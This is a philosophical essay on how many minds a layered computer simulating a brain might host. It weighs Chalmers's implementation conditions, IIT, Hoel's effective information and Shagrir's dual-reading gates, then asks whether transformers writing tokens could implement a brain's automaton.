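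### Counting every level

Chalmers holds that there is no canonical mapping from a physical object to "the" computation it performs. His own desktop computer, for example, was running the text editor Emacs, a clock program and parts of these at once. Someone may care about one of these more than the others, but whether the computer implements it is an objective matter. On this view, all four organizations in the stack are real, and each has whatever consequences it would have alone. If Chalmers's principle is true, the brain's organization is enough for a mind. The principle doesn't apply to the gates, the processor or the interpreter, so it gives no reason to think they have minds or could take away the simulated brain's mind.

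Apart from this verdict, the best argument for the rule is that we treat levels this way elsewhere. A gas has a temperature and also consists of moving molecules, and the two facts are compatible. If a certain pattern of cause and effect is enough for a mind, it's hard to see why another pattern in the same matter would remove the mind.

The rule may produce too many minds, though. A brain that implements an automaton of neurons may also implement a finer one, in which each branch of a neuron is a component. If both are enough for a mind, and a mind belongs to a physical system paired with an automaton, then one brain seems to have two minds with the same experiences. In a remark from 1996 that Shagrir quotes in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Chalmers allowed for two minds in a system that implements "two independent automata". The state of the branches determines the state of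 the neurons, so the automata aren't independent, which suggests that we should count one mind. But Chalmers doesn't explain in that remark what independence requires, which matters when one mind simulates another.

### Letting one level win

Under IIT's exclusion postulate, only one level counts, and in the stack it would probably be the level of small groups of circuit elements. Proponents justify the postulate partly by arguing that an experience is definite, so a person has one experience with certain contents and not also a second one with only some of those contents.

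Introspection probably can't support so much. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026) includes unity, the joining of everything a subject experiences at one moment into a single experience, among ten features that might be essential to consciousness. He argues that neither introspection nor analysis of the concept can establish which of the ten are essential. Even if every experience is unified and definite, a second experience could exist in some of the same matter, and the first subject couldn't notice it.

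The neuroscientist Erik Hoel ranks levels differently, by effective information (EI), which roughly measures how much the state we put a system in now affects its next state. In *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013) used EI to argue that a coarse description of a system can have more causal power than a fine one.

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, gives the definition. Take a system with n states, set it to each of them equally often, and record the probabilities of the next states. Let Eᵢ be the distribution of next states after setting the system to state i, and let E be the average of all these distributions. Then

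EI = (1/n) × Σᵢ D(Eᵢ ‖ E)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure, in bits, of how far one distribution departs from another. EI is low if transitions are noisy or if many states lead to the same next state. Its maximum is log₂ n, which a system reaches only if each state leads to a single next state that no other state leads to. EI divided by this maximum is the system's effectiveness.

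Hoel's simplest example has eight states. Each of the first seven leads to any of those seven with probability 1/7, and the eighth always leads to itself. Averaged over all eight starting states, each next state has a probability of 1/8. Setting the system to one of the first seven states therefore contributes log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits, and setting it to the eighth contributes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The average is about 0.54 bits (Hoel gives 0.55). Grouping the first seven states into one leaves two states. This discards detail, but each of the two states always leads to itself, so EI rises to one bit. Hoel calls this increase in EI causal emergence.

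A coarse description can have a higher EI than the detailed one even without noise. A network of six AND gates in Hoel's paper is fully deterministic, but its EI is only 2.43 bits because many of its states have the same successor. This happens because an AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four input combinations. The best coarse description of the network has eight states and an EI of 3 bits.

The argument for ranking levels this way comes from communication engineering. A noisy channel carries the most information if the sender uses a code that avoids signals the receiver would confuse. Hoel thinks that a coarse description can similarly exploit a system's causal structure, which would explain why scientists who study large things find causes that a list of particles would hide. According to Closer To Truth's *Hoel’s Causal Emergence*, he also holds that consciousness arises where a large-scale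 causal structure has more causal power than its small-scale parts.

Critics doubt that the extra causal power is real. In the eight-state example, an experimenter using the fine description sets the lone state in one trial out of eight, and one using the coarse description sets it in half of them. If the coarse description kept the original weights, 7/8 and 1/8, it would also have 0.54 bits, and the gain would disappear. Aaronson objects to this change of weights in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*. Hoel can reply that an experimenter with two options would naturally try each equally often, as in a randomized trial. That is a sensible way to measure how well someone could control the system, but it's less clear that it measures what the levels do when nobody is intervening.

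*Causal Emergence* (2022) raises the related objection that interventions on the coarse states are ambiguous. In another of Hoel's eight-state examples, the seven grouped states lead to different next states, so setting the system to the group has no definite effect until someone specifies how often to choose each member.

### Effective information in the register machine

The machine that runs the two-part automaton is small enough for an exact comparison. With the input held at 0, it has 64 states, each given by the contents of X, Y, SPARE and OUT and the processor's position among its four instructions. The machine is deterministic and its possible next states are equally common, so EI is log₂ of the number of different next states. Each instruction overwrites one cell with a copy of another, so exactly two states lead to each next state. The 64 states therefore have 32 different next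 states, and EI is 5 bits. The same method gives the other values in the table.

| Description | States | EI in bits | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole machine, one instruction at a time | 64 | 5 | 83% |
| Whole machine, four instructions at a time | 64 | 4 | 67% |
| The guest, x and y once per lap | 4 | 2 | 100% |
| The processor's position alone, one instruction at a time | 4 | 2 | 100% |
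| Whether x and y differ, once per lap | 2 | 1 | 100% |

The guest loses if organizations are compared by total EI. Hoel intends larger systems to score higher. In his example, a dial that sets a lamp to any of 256 brightness levels has 8 bits, and an ordinary light switch has 1. But in a computer, this lets irrelevant parts determine the outcome. A memory cell that nothing reads or writes keeps its value perfectly, so it adds one bit to the machine's total, and a gigabyte of idle memory would add about eight billion bits.

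Ranking by effectiveness doesn't single out the guest either. The guest scores higher than the whole machine, but no higher than the processor's position, which is only a counter, or the single fact of whether x and y differ, so the ranking isn't much use for finding minds.

Neurons are noisy, so a coarse description of a brain may score higher under Hoel's rule than a detailed one. Digital circuits suppress noise at the lowest levels, so moving to a higher level of description raises the score less. Even when a simulated neuron is noisy, the noise usually comes from a pseudorandom generator, which is deterministic. Hoel's rule could therefore select a coarse level in a brain but the hardware level in a computer that simulates it.

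Hoel's new theory in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) treats a system's scales, such as a computer's circuitry, machine code and operating system, as slices of a single higher-dimensional object. It is meant to identify the scales that contribute something of their own, beyond compressing what happens at lower scales. If several scales can do this, no single scale has to be the one that counts, and the theory moves closer to Chalmers's practice of counting every level.

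### The level that fixes behaviour

For brains, Chalmers also requires the relevant level to be fine enough to determine behaviour. If experience depended on still finer detail, it could change without the person noticing, a result he rejects in the dancing qualia argument.

Suppose the stack controls a robot. The simulated brain's rules determine how the robot moves, and so do the rules of the interpreter, the processor and the gates, as long as we include the program and the data in their states. All four levels pass, so we can use the test to exclude descriptions that are too coarse, but not to choose among those that are fine enough.

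We could add that only the coarsest sufficient level counts. That would select the simulated brain, since it is the machine's highest level. But whether a level is sufficient depends on which behaviour we include. If the power supply falters and the robot's arm freezes, the gates and their voltages explain why, but the simulated neurons' rules don't cover power supplies. The rules of the brain's automaton likewise don't cover a person fainting from lack of oxygen, so the test must be limited to behaviour under normal conditions. Someone then has to decide what is normal for a machine that could be running a different program tomorrow.

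The test works better for deciding which of a brain's automata we should simulate. Once we have chosen one, Chalmers uses his more permissive rule to conclude that the host's other levels don't matter.

*From cacophony to hierarchy*, the 2026 paper on assessing AI consciousness, leaves the choice of level to each theory. It starts from the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical implementation. Grouping states that don't differ in the relevant respect turns a finer level into a coarser one. For example, all machines that run the same sorting algorithm belong to one group at the level of algorithms. A theory's critical level is the coarsest one that still keeps everything consciousness depends on. At a coarser level, two systems could look the same but differ in experience, and a finer level only adds irrelevant detail.

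The critical level is the relation between inputs and outputs for a behaviourist, and the algorithm for a computational functionalist. Marr's implementation level is too broad to separate the remaining theories, so the paper divides it into intrinsic causal structure, the functions of an organism, and the organism's relations with its environment. The paper adds a level only if some serious theory places consciousness there and the properties involved can't be expressed at the next coarser level, so its list of five could grow.

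This approach doesn't presuppose any of the theories it compares, and it makes explicit an assumption in each one that usually stays hidden. But choosing the level of algorithms doesn't settle which organization in the stack counts, because the interpreter and the simulated brain are both algorithms that the same physical machine runs. In the paper's formal version, a map takes each physical state of the machine to a state of its algorithm, and this machine has several such maps, including one to the interpreter's states and another to the simulated brain's. A functionalist would probably say that any algorithm of the right kind counts, which is Chalmers's rule restricted to the level of algorithms.

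### Two minds in one machine

If every level counts, host and guest each have a mind whenever their own organization is enough for one. An ordinary computer simulating a brain gives us no reason to expect a second mind, since the interpreter doesn't have a brain's organization. But the demon who memorizes a brain simulation and runs it in its head already has a mind, and Chalmers expects two subjects in that case, as he does with the ant inside the skull.

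The comparison with the ant is slightly misleading, because the ant could walk about without affecting the demon's thoughts, whereas every step of the memorized simulation consists of the demon remembering and calculating something. The demon's neurons also determine the state of the simulated brain, just as the branches of neurons determine the state of the neurons. If that dependence was a reason to count only one mind in an ordinary brain, it seems to be a reason to count only one here.

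A better criterion is whether the two descriptions cover the same activity. An automaton of neurons describes the same activity as the finer automaton of branches, in less detail. The simulated brain's automaton describes only one thing the demon is doing and omits the demon's perceptions, wishes and boredom. If the simulated person is enjoying a meal while the demon is hungry, we can hardly attribute both states to one subject. This criterion supports Chalmers's answer, but it makes the number of minds depend on a judgement about when two descriptions cover the same activity.

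If only one of a machine's organizations counts, the demon and the person it simulates can't both have experiences. Under IIT, the demon's brain would presumably have more integrated information than the simulation, so the simulated person would have no experience, however accurate the demon's calculations.

Shagrir argues that Chalmers's conditions allow two minds in the same matter even when neither simulates the other. He describes a gate with three bands of output voltage. If both inputs are above 5 volts, it emits more than 5. If both are below 2.5, it emits less than 2.5. In all other cases it emits something in between. We can read the voltages as bits by putting the line between 0 and 1 either at 5 volts or at 2.5:

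| Inputs | Output | Read with the line at 5 volts | Read with the line at 2.5 volts |
|---|---|---|---|
| both above 5 | above 5 | 1, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| one above 5, one below 2.5 | 2.5 to 5 | 1, 0 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| both between 2.5 and 5 | 2.5 to 5 | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| both below 2.5 | below 2.5 | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

The device is an AND gate if the line between 0 and 1 is drawn at 5 volts, and an OR gate if it is drawn at 2.5. Both readings hold for every input, so Chalmers's conditions allow both. Both probably also meet Kanai and Ma's requirement that the states be the system's own, because the gate responds differently to voltages above and below each line.

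Another of Shagrir's gates is an AND gate under both readings. If both inputs are 3 volts, the output is 3 volts, so the gate computes 0 AND 0 = 0 under one reading and 1 AND 1 = 1 under the other. Shagrir concludes that a machine made of suitable gates could run the same mind's automaton twice at once, in different states. One mind might see a wholly red ball while the other saw a wholly blue one.

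The construction needs a repair before it could apply to a brain. A brain's automaton must include rules that turn a 1 into a 0, because some neurons inhibit others. A wire with three voltage bands can represent three pairs of bits: 0 under both readings, 1 under both, or 0 at the higher line and 1 at the lower. A NOT gate that received the last pair would have to output its reverse, which no voltage on the wire represents. Shagrir's own example of a gate that is XOR under one reading and NAND under the other fails for a similar reason. When both inputs are 3 volts, the gate emits between 2.5 and 5 volts, which is a 1 under the NAND reading, but NAND requires a 0.

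Four bands would be enough, because a wire could then carry any pair of bits, and engineers could build a gate for any pair of functions. But such a machine is much like a computer that runs two programs side by side, with each wire carrying one bit for each program. Chalmers has already accepted that two complex AI programs on one computer might have two minds. So Shagrir's conclusion still holds, although the example is less strange than it seems.

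In *Can a Brain Possess Two Minds?* (2012), Shagrir uses the possibility of two minds in one brain to raise three objections to the view that the right computational structure is enough for a mind. First, if the eyes and muscles serve one of the minds, the other is deluded about its surroundings and can't control the body, and it's hard to say how anyone could know which of the two they are. Chalmers can reply that an object is extremely unlikely to implement a second automaton as complex as a brain's by accident, so we have no reason to suspect that our own neurons do.

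Shagrir also thinks the result undermines the idea that mental facts depend on physical ones, since two minds with different experiences share every physical fact about one machine. Pairing a system with an automaton helps with this objection, because the machine's physical facts determine which automata it implements, and each automaton determines one mind's experiences.

His remaining objection is that computation couldn't be the foundation for a science of the mind if a brain performed several equally complex computations. A scientist who had found one of them would still need a reason to think that it explained the person's actions. The test of what fixes behaviour can provide one. Only one of the two automata has outputs that move the muscles as its rules would lead us to expect, and the scientist wants that one, even if the other also has a mind.

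### Putnam's rule against nesting

Hilary Putnam proposed a restriction that would rule out some cases of several minds. In 1967, while defending the view that pain is a functional state of a whole organism, he added that no organism that feels pain can be divided into parts that each have the kind of organization pain requires. He wanted to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single subject of pain. He had little other support for the rule, whereas proponents of IIT derive a similar restriction from a general principle.

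If a conscious guest counts as a part of its host, Putnam's rule implies that the host as a whole isn't conscious. This causes no problem for an ordinary computer. But it is hard to believe that the demon would stop feeling anything when it began to run the simulation and recover when it took a break, even though its own brain worked normally throughout.

A narrower reading emphasizes the word "separately". Bees can live apart from the swarm for a while, but the demon's memories of simulated neurons do nothing unless the demon works on them. On this reading, the demon still has feelings, and the rule doesn't restrict simulations that depend on their host's processor.

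Human brains are a problem for Putnam's rule on either reading. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a whole cerebral hemisphere, and some patients still function, though with impairments. Blackmon (2016), in *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions*, argues that if minds depend on the intrinsic physical properties of things like brains, then a typical human brain hosts many minds at once. If each hemisphere could support a mind without the other, the rule would imply that an intact brain as a whole has no mind. One reply is that a hemisphere in an intact brain isn't organized as it would be alone, because it constantly receives signals from the other. But that reply also raises the question of whether a guest is separate enough from its host for the rule to apply.

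### Pausing, slowing and copying

Chalmers's conditions specify which state follows which, but not how long a transition takes. Suppose we stop the processor for an hour when the register machine is at the start of a lap with (1,0) in X and Y. When the processor resumes, the machine goes to (0,1), as it would have anyway, and the guest contains no record of the gap. But a simulated person connected to a camera would notice that the scene had suddenly changed, much as a patient does after an anaesthetic.

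It is less clear whether the guest has an experience during the hour. On a strict reading, the conditions fail while the processor is off, because being in (1,0) no longer causes the machine to enter (0,1). On a lenient reading, the guest is in the middle of a very long step. IIT gives a definite answer for a chip whose own circuits form a conscious system. If the chip's clock stops and every unit keeps its state, no unit affects any other, so integrated information falls to zero and the experience stops until the clock starts again.

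Slowing the guest leaves its sequence of states unchanged, but it might matter if experience depends on physical duration. One of Schwitzgebel's ten features is the "specious presence" of experiences, which seem to extend over a fraction of a second to a few seconds. If this extension depends on the order of brain states, slowing the guest should preserve it, because a simulated second still has a thousand guest steps of one millisecond each. If it depends on physical time, a simulation that runs a thousand times too slowly may lack it. Chalmers's view favours the first. Slowing the guest can also change Hoel's total for a trivial reason. If an engineer did it by adding a separate counter with 1,024 values, the counter alone could add 10 bits to the hardware's score and none to the guest's.

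Copying a guest's saved state to a disk creates no second mind on any of these views, because the file does nothing until a machine runs it. Two identical running copies raise the question of whether there is one experience or two. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues on ethical and epistemological grounds that two brains in identical states would have two experiences. *From cacophony to hierarchy* cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning that conscious AI systems could lead to an explosion of suffering because people can copy them and run them at high speed. His point about copying assumes that identical copies count separately.

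Functionalists can accept this even though the copies have the same organization. *Functionalism and the Number of Minds* points out that a functionalist may hold that two people who think "I am a person" have different thoughts, because "I" refers to a different person in each case.

Counting becomes difficult when the copies interact. Some computers store every value three times and take a majority vote to correct errors. Suppose a machine runs the two-part automaton this way and votes after every guest step. If we change one copy of y, the other two outvote it and the change has no effect. No single copy follows the guest's rules under intervention, so by Chalmers's conditions there is one guest, whose y is the three cells together. Without the vote, there are three guests. If the machine votes only once every thousand steps, a changed copy follows the guest's rules for up to a thousand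 steps before the others overwrite it, so neither one nor three seems quite right.

Bostrom argues that a system that has unreliable components or is only partly parallel can, in a sense, have a fractional number of qualitatively identical experiences. He thinks this affects what we should learn from Chalmers's neuron-replacement scenarios, since the amount of a person's experience might change during the replacement while its character stayed the same.

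## What changes when the host is a transformer

The register machine keeps x in one cell and y in another and overwrites both on every cycle. A transformer that writes text appends each result to what it has already written, so each new value of a simulated neuron would be in a new place and the old values would remain. The conditions on parts and interventions apply to this host too, but it is less obvious what they imply.

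### Rules in the weights, state in the text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. It converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each with an attention stage and a feed-forward stage. In the attention stage, the network compares each position's query vector with the key vectors at earlier positions. It then gives that position a weighted average of the earlier positions' value vectors, with the most weight where query and key match best. The feed-forward stage transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the network uses the final position's vector to score every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the network again.

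The network's weights stay fixed while the model writes. Only the text changes, so the state of a simulated automaton has to be in the text or in vectors computed from it. The network can apply the automaton's rules directly if they are in the weights. If the rules are instead a table in the prompt, the weights have to contain an interpreter that finds the right line, which adds a level between the hardware and the simulated automaton.

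A feed-forward stage can apply simple rules exactly. Its units often calculate relu(a), which is a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. If x and u are bits, relu(x + u) − 2 × relu(x + u − 1) is x XOR u. In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) use relu(z − θ + 1) − relu(z − θ) for a neuron that fires when its summed input z reaches a threshold θ. For whole-number z, this is 1 if z is at least θ and 0 otherwise.

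Attention fetches the values that the rules need. In Tzamos's *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (2026), an entry with index j has the key (2j, −j²), and a query for index i is (i, 1). The attention score is their dot product, 2ij − j², which equals i² − (i − j)² and is therefore highest when j = i.

### What the universality proofs assume

A system is Turing complete if it can simulate every Turing machine and so carry out any computation. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, proved that transformers are Turing complete. In their construction, each new output vector corresponds to one step of the Turing machine and records the machine's state and the symbol under its head. No vector holds the whole tape. Instead, the attention stage recovers the contents of a tape cell by copying the symbol that the machine wrote there the last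 time its head was on that cell.

The proof relies on hard attention, which takes everything from the best match, whereas trained models usually use softmax attention, which gives every earlier position some weight. It also assumes numbers of unlimited precision, chiefly for encoding positions. The network that Chawla and Dhiman use stores numbers in bfloat16, which represents every whole number up to 256 exactly but not every larger one. Tzamos's keys use the square of the index, so they would already be inexact at index 17, whose square is 289. With any fixed precision, a transformer of this kind can distinguish only finitely many positions, and Pérez and colleagues show that it is then no longer Turing complete.

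Later proofs relax these assumptions. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) replaces hard attention with softmax. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the precision of the attention weights grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps. For 10¹⁴ steps, this double logarithm is less than 6 in base 2. But according to *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), most proofs supply a different transformer for each maximum length. The paper shows that no single transformer with finite precision can simulate every Turing machine on inputs of every length.

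Simulating a brain's automaton doesn't require this generality, because the automaton has a fixed number of parts with finitely many states each. One transformer built for that size would be enough, so the limits of finite precision are no objection in principle.

Qiao and colleagues also prove a more relevant result about fixed transformers with L layers. Changing any one token except the last changes the network's output by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, where n is the length of the text. This bound falls towards zero as the text grows, even for the second-to-last token. A simulated neuron's present state would therefore have less and less influence on the neurons that depend on it. A designer could prevent this by limiting how far back attention reaches, so that n stops growing.

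Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, avoid the growing text. Their network takes in a table whose columns hold a program, a scratchpad and memory, and its whole output becomes the next input. Nine layers can carry out a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere in the program if the result isn't positive. This instruction alone can express any computation if the table has enough columns for the memory. Giannou and colleagues caution that they set the weights by hand, which is nothing like how real language models acquire theirs. Like the other proofs, theirs shows that suitable weights exist, not that any trained model has them.

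### Programs that run inside transformers

Engineers have since built working versions. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) runs programs written in a subset of C on a looped eight-layer transformer with 22 kinds of instruction. Each pass through the network executes one instruction, and the machine's entire state is a fixed-size table of 155 by 1,024 numbers. The last layer corrects any stored value that has drifted slightly from −1 or +1, as digital gates do with their voltages.

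Tzamos and others at the company Percepta built an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level programming language, into the weights of a seven-layer transformer. The transformer only appends to its text, adding at most five tokens per instruction, and it reads an address by looking up the value most recently stored there. Percepta says the system writes more than 30,000 tokens a second and solves hard Sudoku puzzles without error.

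Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, prove that a growing text can serve as a computer's memory with modest overhead. Their transformer records every change to memory as an address followed by a value. To read an address, it finds the rightmost entry for that address and copies the value.

In one kind of transformer a memory cell is a fixed column that the network rewrites, and in the other it is the most recent entry. A looped transformer could give x and y a column each and update both in one pass, much like the two wired gates. Today's language models add to a growing text, so the second kind is the harder and more important case.

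### The two-part automaton as written-out tokens

The following transcript is a constructed illustration, not a published experiment. Each guest step adds three tokens to the text: the current x, the current y, and the external input u. The automaton starts at (0,0) and receives one pulse at step 0.

| Step | x | y | u | How the network gets x and y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | starting state |
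| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | x copies 0; y is 0 XOR 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | x copies 1; y is 0 XOR 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | x copies 0; y is 1 XOR 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | x copies 1; y is 0 XOR 0 |

The text reads 001 010 100 010 100. To fill an x slot, the network copies the token two places back, which is the previous y. To fill a y slot, it takes the XOR of the tokens four places back and two places back, which are the previous x and u. The network needs no counterpart to SPARE, because the old x is still in the text when it computes the new y. For the same reason, the last finished group of three always gives a complete guest state, even while the network is writing the next one.

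In a run without input, every token is 0. If we change the y of step 2 to 1 as soon as it appears, the outputs are 0 0 0 1 0, as the guest's rules require. Leaving that token at 1 for the rest of the run has no further effect, because it acts only on the x of step 3. Holding y at 1 means changing every new y token as it appears, which gives 0 0 0 1 1. In this respect the transcript resembles the unfolded circuit, where each y is a separate node that nothing changes once it is set.

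The transformer differs from the unfolded circuit in how it computes those values. The circuit has a separate gate for each y, while the transformer uses the same weights for all of them. An engineer could therefore hold y at 1 for the rest of the run by changing the weights once, so that every y slot receives a 1. No single change to the circuit would do this. The transformer can also run for as long as its memory allows without added gates. So the rule for y has a fixed location in the transformer's weights, although the value of y is written to a new slot each time.

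### Whether "the latest y" is a part

Under Chalmers's strict requirement that components occupy distinct regions, no part of the transcript is y, because y appears somewhere new at each step. Under the looser requirement that one short rule recover each component at every step, the transcript does have such a part. The rule "the middle token of the last finished group" finds y at every step, from every starting state, without anyone having to work out the run beforehand. This is much like following a pointer in virtual memory.

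The way computers manage memory also favours the looser requirement. The network in the example never uses a token more than four places back, so the computer could erase older tokens and reuse their cells. If it kept exactly two groups of three, y would alternate between two cells, as it does in a program that keeps two copies of the state. Chawla and Dhiman's system stores recent characters in a ring buffer, a block of memory that is overwritten from the beginning once it is full. If the latest y counted as a part when the computer reused cells but not when it kept everything, the host's causal organization would depend on when the computer frees memory, even though the network's calculations stayed the same. Someone who counts only the hardware's own structure could accept that, but others have little reason to.

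The physical part that serves as y, though, is usually the token's stored key and value vectors rather than the token itself. To save time, a computer that runs a language model stores these vectors for each position at every layer, and later positions read them instead of processing the text again. Changing a 0 to a 1 in the text on the screen affects nothing else if the stored vectors stay the same, so an intervention on y has to change the vectors.

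In a trained network, the vectors at the y position may also carry information about x, because attention mixes earlier tokens into them. The vectors would then fail Mallah's condition that one component's physical state must not carry information about the present values of others. Weights set by hand can keep the values separate, so two transformers that write the same text may differ in whether they have the brain's causal organization.

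If the network writes one token per guest step, choosing among four tokens that stand for (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), whether it has separate parts for x and y still depends on its vectors and not on how the text looks. Judged by its text, this host is like the dial with four positions, which has no part that is x. But the network could turn each token into a vector with one number for x and another for y, and compute with the two separately. Chawla and Dhiman's system does something similar. Each of its 8,192 special tokens combines one of 64 characters with one of 128 positions, and the first layer receives the two as separate groups of numbers.

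### Stepping, shortcuts and stories

A transformer can produce the right answer about an automaton without going through its states. In the two-part automaton, x is always the previous y, so the rule for y makes each y equal to the y from two steps earlier XORed with the latest input. Starting from rest, the output at step t is therefore 1 exactly when the number of 1s among the inputs at steps t − 2, t − 4, t − 6 and so on is odd. One attention stage could add up those inputs, and a feed-forward stage could then check whether the sum is odd. The network would give the output for step 1,000 without computing x or y for any step in between.

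*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) shows that such shortcuts are common. A network with far fewer layers than the automaton has steps can compute the result of a run without going through the steps one by one, and for some automata the number of layers needn't grow with the length of the run. The proofs use Krohn-Rhodes theory, the source of the one-way chains of automata mentioned earlier. In experiments, transformers also learned shortcuts through ordinary training. A trained transformer's correct report of an automaton's final state is therefore weak evidence that it went through the earlier states. A brain's automaton probably has no shortcut of manageable size, but a network might still learn one for a small piece of it, such as a group of neurons that fire in a regular rhythm.

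A language model can also write plausible text about a simulation without running one. Asked to simulate a brain, it might write that neuron 5,000 has fired and that activity is spreading through the visual cortex. Unless something in the network holds a value for each of the other neurons and applies their rules, the next sentence depends only on what such reports usually look like. In that case, the critics are right to compare the simulation to a map or a story. The same could happen with the two-part automaton, because a model can easily continue the pattern 0 1 0 1 without applying the automaton's rules. One could test for this by sending a second pulse and checking whether the output stops alternating, as the guest's rules require.

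Of these three systems, only the one that steps through every state is a candidate for implementing the automaton, because Chalmers's conditions require each state to bring about the next. The text alone may not show which system produced it. A shortcut network could calculate x and y for every step directly from the inputs and print a transcript identical to the one in the table. But if we changed a printed y from 0 to 1, the next x wouldn't change, because the network doesn't use the printed value.

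### Looking for the states inside the network

If the states are in the vectors rather than the text, a tester can't simply edit a token, and may not know how the network encodes a 1. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work inside, use interchange interventions instead. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, they run the network on one input, copy some of its internal values, and insert them into a run on another input.

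For the two-part automaton, the first run could have a pulse at step 1, which puts the guest at (0,1) at step 2. The second run has no input, so its guest is at (0,0). We copy the vectors we think hold y at step 2 from the first run into the second. If we are right, the second run's outputs should change to 0 0 0 1 0, just as they do when we set y to 1 once. If nothing changes, or if the present output changes too, those vectors don't hold y alone.

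*Causal Abstraction* (2023) builds a general theory on such tests. A simple model, here the automaton, is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on its variables correspond to interventions on the network and have the same effects. This condition is close to Kanai and Ma's matching of interventions and readings, and it applies directly to trained transformers. When the match is imperfect, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that have the predicted effect. Like other measures of approximate matching, it depends on which swaps the researchers try.

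The test also depends on how freely researchers may choose the mapping between the network's values and the automaton's. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently powerful mapping can match any neural network to any algorithm, so passing the test with such a mapping tells us nothing about the network.

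The shortcut for the two-part automaton shows how this can happen. Suppose the mapping uses the raw inputs as they enter the network, and defines y at step 4 as 1 if exactly one of the inputs at steps 1 and 3 is 1. Changing the input at step 3 then counts as changing y, and the later outputs change exactly as the guest's rules require. The shortcut passes, although the network contains no running value of y and the mapping did the calculating, as it did for the rock.

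Most interpretability papers use only linear mappings, which take weighted sums of the network's values. A weighted sum can't detect when exactly one of two bits is 1, so this restriction blocks the trick. But it would also rule out a network that really did keep y in a more complicated code and update it at every step. Sutter and colleagues conclude that, without the restriction, there is no principled way to weigh a mapping's complexity against its accuracy.

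Mallah's conditions might help, because they limit what can be learned from a part, not how complicated the mapping is. The whole history of the run can be worked out from the raw inputs, not only the present y, so the inputs could not serve as y under any mapping. Nobody seems to have combined these conditions with interchange interventions, and a trained network's vectors may carry too much extra information to meet them.

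### The cost of a simulated second

If the automaton takes 1,000 steps per simulated second and the transformer writes one token per neuron at each step, simulating the brain's 8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons for one second takes 8.6 × 10¹³ tokens. At a million tokens a second, writing them would take about 2.7 years. Present systems are much slower. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* cites 1,500 tokens a second for a model with 70 billion weights, and at that speed it would take about 1,800 years. Even at the 30,000 tokens a second that Tzamos reports for a tiny network, it would take about 90 years.

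One token per update is enough only if the neurons always appear in the same order, so that a token's position shows which neuron it describes. Otherwise each update would also need an address. Distinguishing 8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons takes 37 binary digits, and 37 extra tokens per update would turn 2.7 years into about a century. Even with a fixed order, a neuron's inputs from the previous step can be almost two full steps back in the text, so the network would need access to about 1.7 × 10¹¹ earlier tokens.

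The time a simulation takes also depends on whether the transformer's weights apply the neurons' rules directly or implement a general-purpose processor that applies them. Chawla and Dhiman compare the two approaches for a guest that is itself a small language model. They trained a story generator whose calculations fit exactly into extra layers of a larger model, which then writes one token for each character of the story. The other system, QwenPU, is a processor that Divyansh Agrawal compiled into a language model. It runs a different story generator as a program and needs about 25,000 tokens per character. Chawla and Dhiman estimate that each QwenPU token advances the guest by about six multiplications by a weight, compared with 1.26 million operations per token in their own system. If a simulated neuron had 1,000 inputs to weigh at every step, a processor like QwenPU would need about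 170 tokens per update, and the simulated second would take roughly 450 years at a million tokens a second.

A looped transformer with a column for every neuron could in principle update the whole brain in one pass, so it would need only 1,000 passes per simulated second. Each pass would take about 7 × 10²¹ comparisons, because every column is compared with every other. Chalmers's conditions don't mention speed, so these figures don't rule out a transformer implementing a brain's automaton, but they do rule out any existing language model doing so by writing out the neurons' states.

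Errors are a more serious problem for implementation. If one update in a billion is wrong, the transformer makes about 86,000 wrong updates per simulated second, or 86 in each guest step. The chance of updating every neuron correctly in a given step is then about 4 in 10³⁸. For 99 percent of steps to be error-free, the error rate would have to be about one in 10¹³.

Testing can't come close to confirming such rates. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, built exact arithmetic circuits into the weights of two pretrained language models and gave each 1,200 problems with six-digit numbers. One model made ten errors and the other made none. Storing the added circuits' numbers in a more precise format removed the ten errors. But a perfect score on 1,200 problems is consistent with a true error rate of about one in 400, and supporting a rate of one in a billion would take about three billion problems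 without a mistake. Chawla and Dhiman found no differences between their compiled generator and an exact reference in 300-character runs, but they say this doesn't verify every possible sequence. Designers can also argue from the construction itself, as Chawla and Dhiman do when they keep every intermediate value within the range that bfloat16 represents exactly.

The importance of 86 errors per step depends on whether we judge reliability for the whole brain or for each neuron. The whole brain's state would almost never change exactly as the automaton's rules require, but each neuron's own rule would hold 999,999,999 times out of a billion. The per-neuron standard is more reasonable if Chalmers's argument from noise is right. But the errors would resemble noise only if they were scattered. A network that wrongly updated the same 86 neurons at every step would have the same error rate but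 would run a different automaton.
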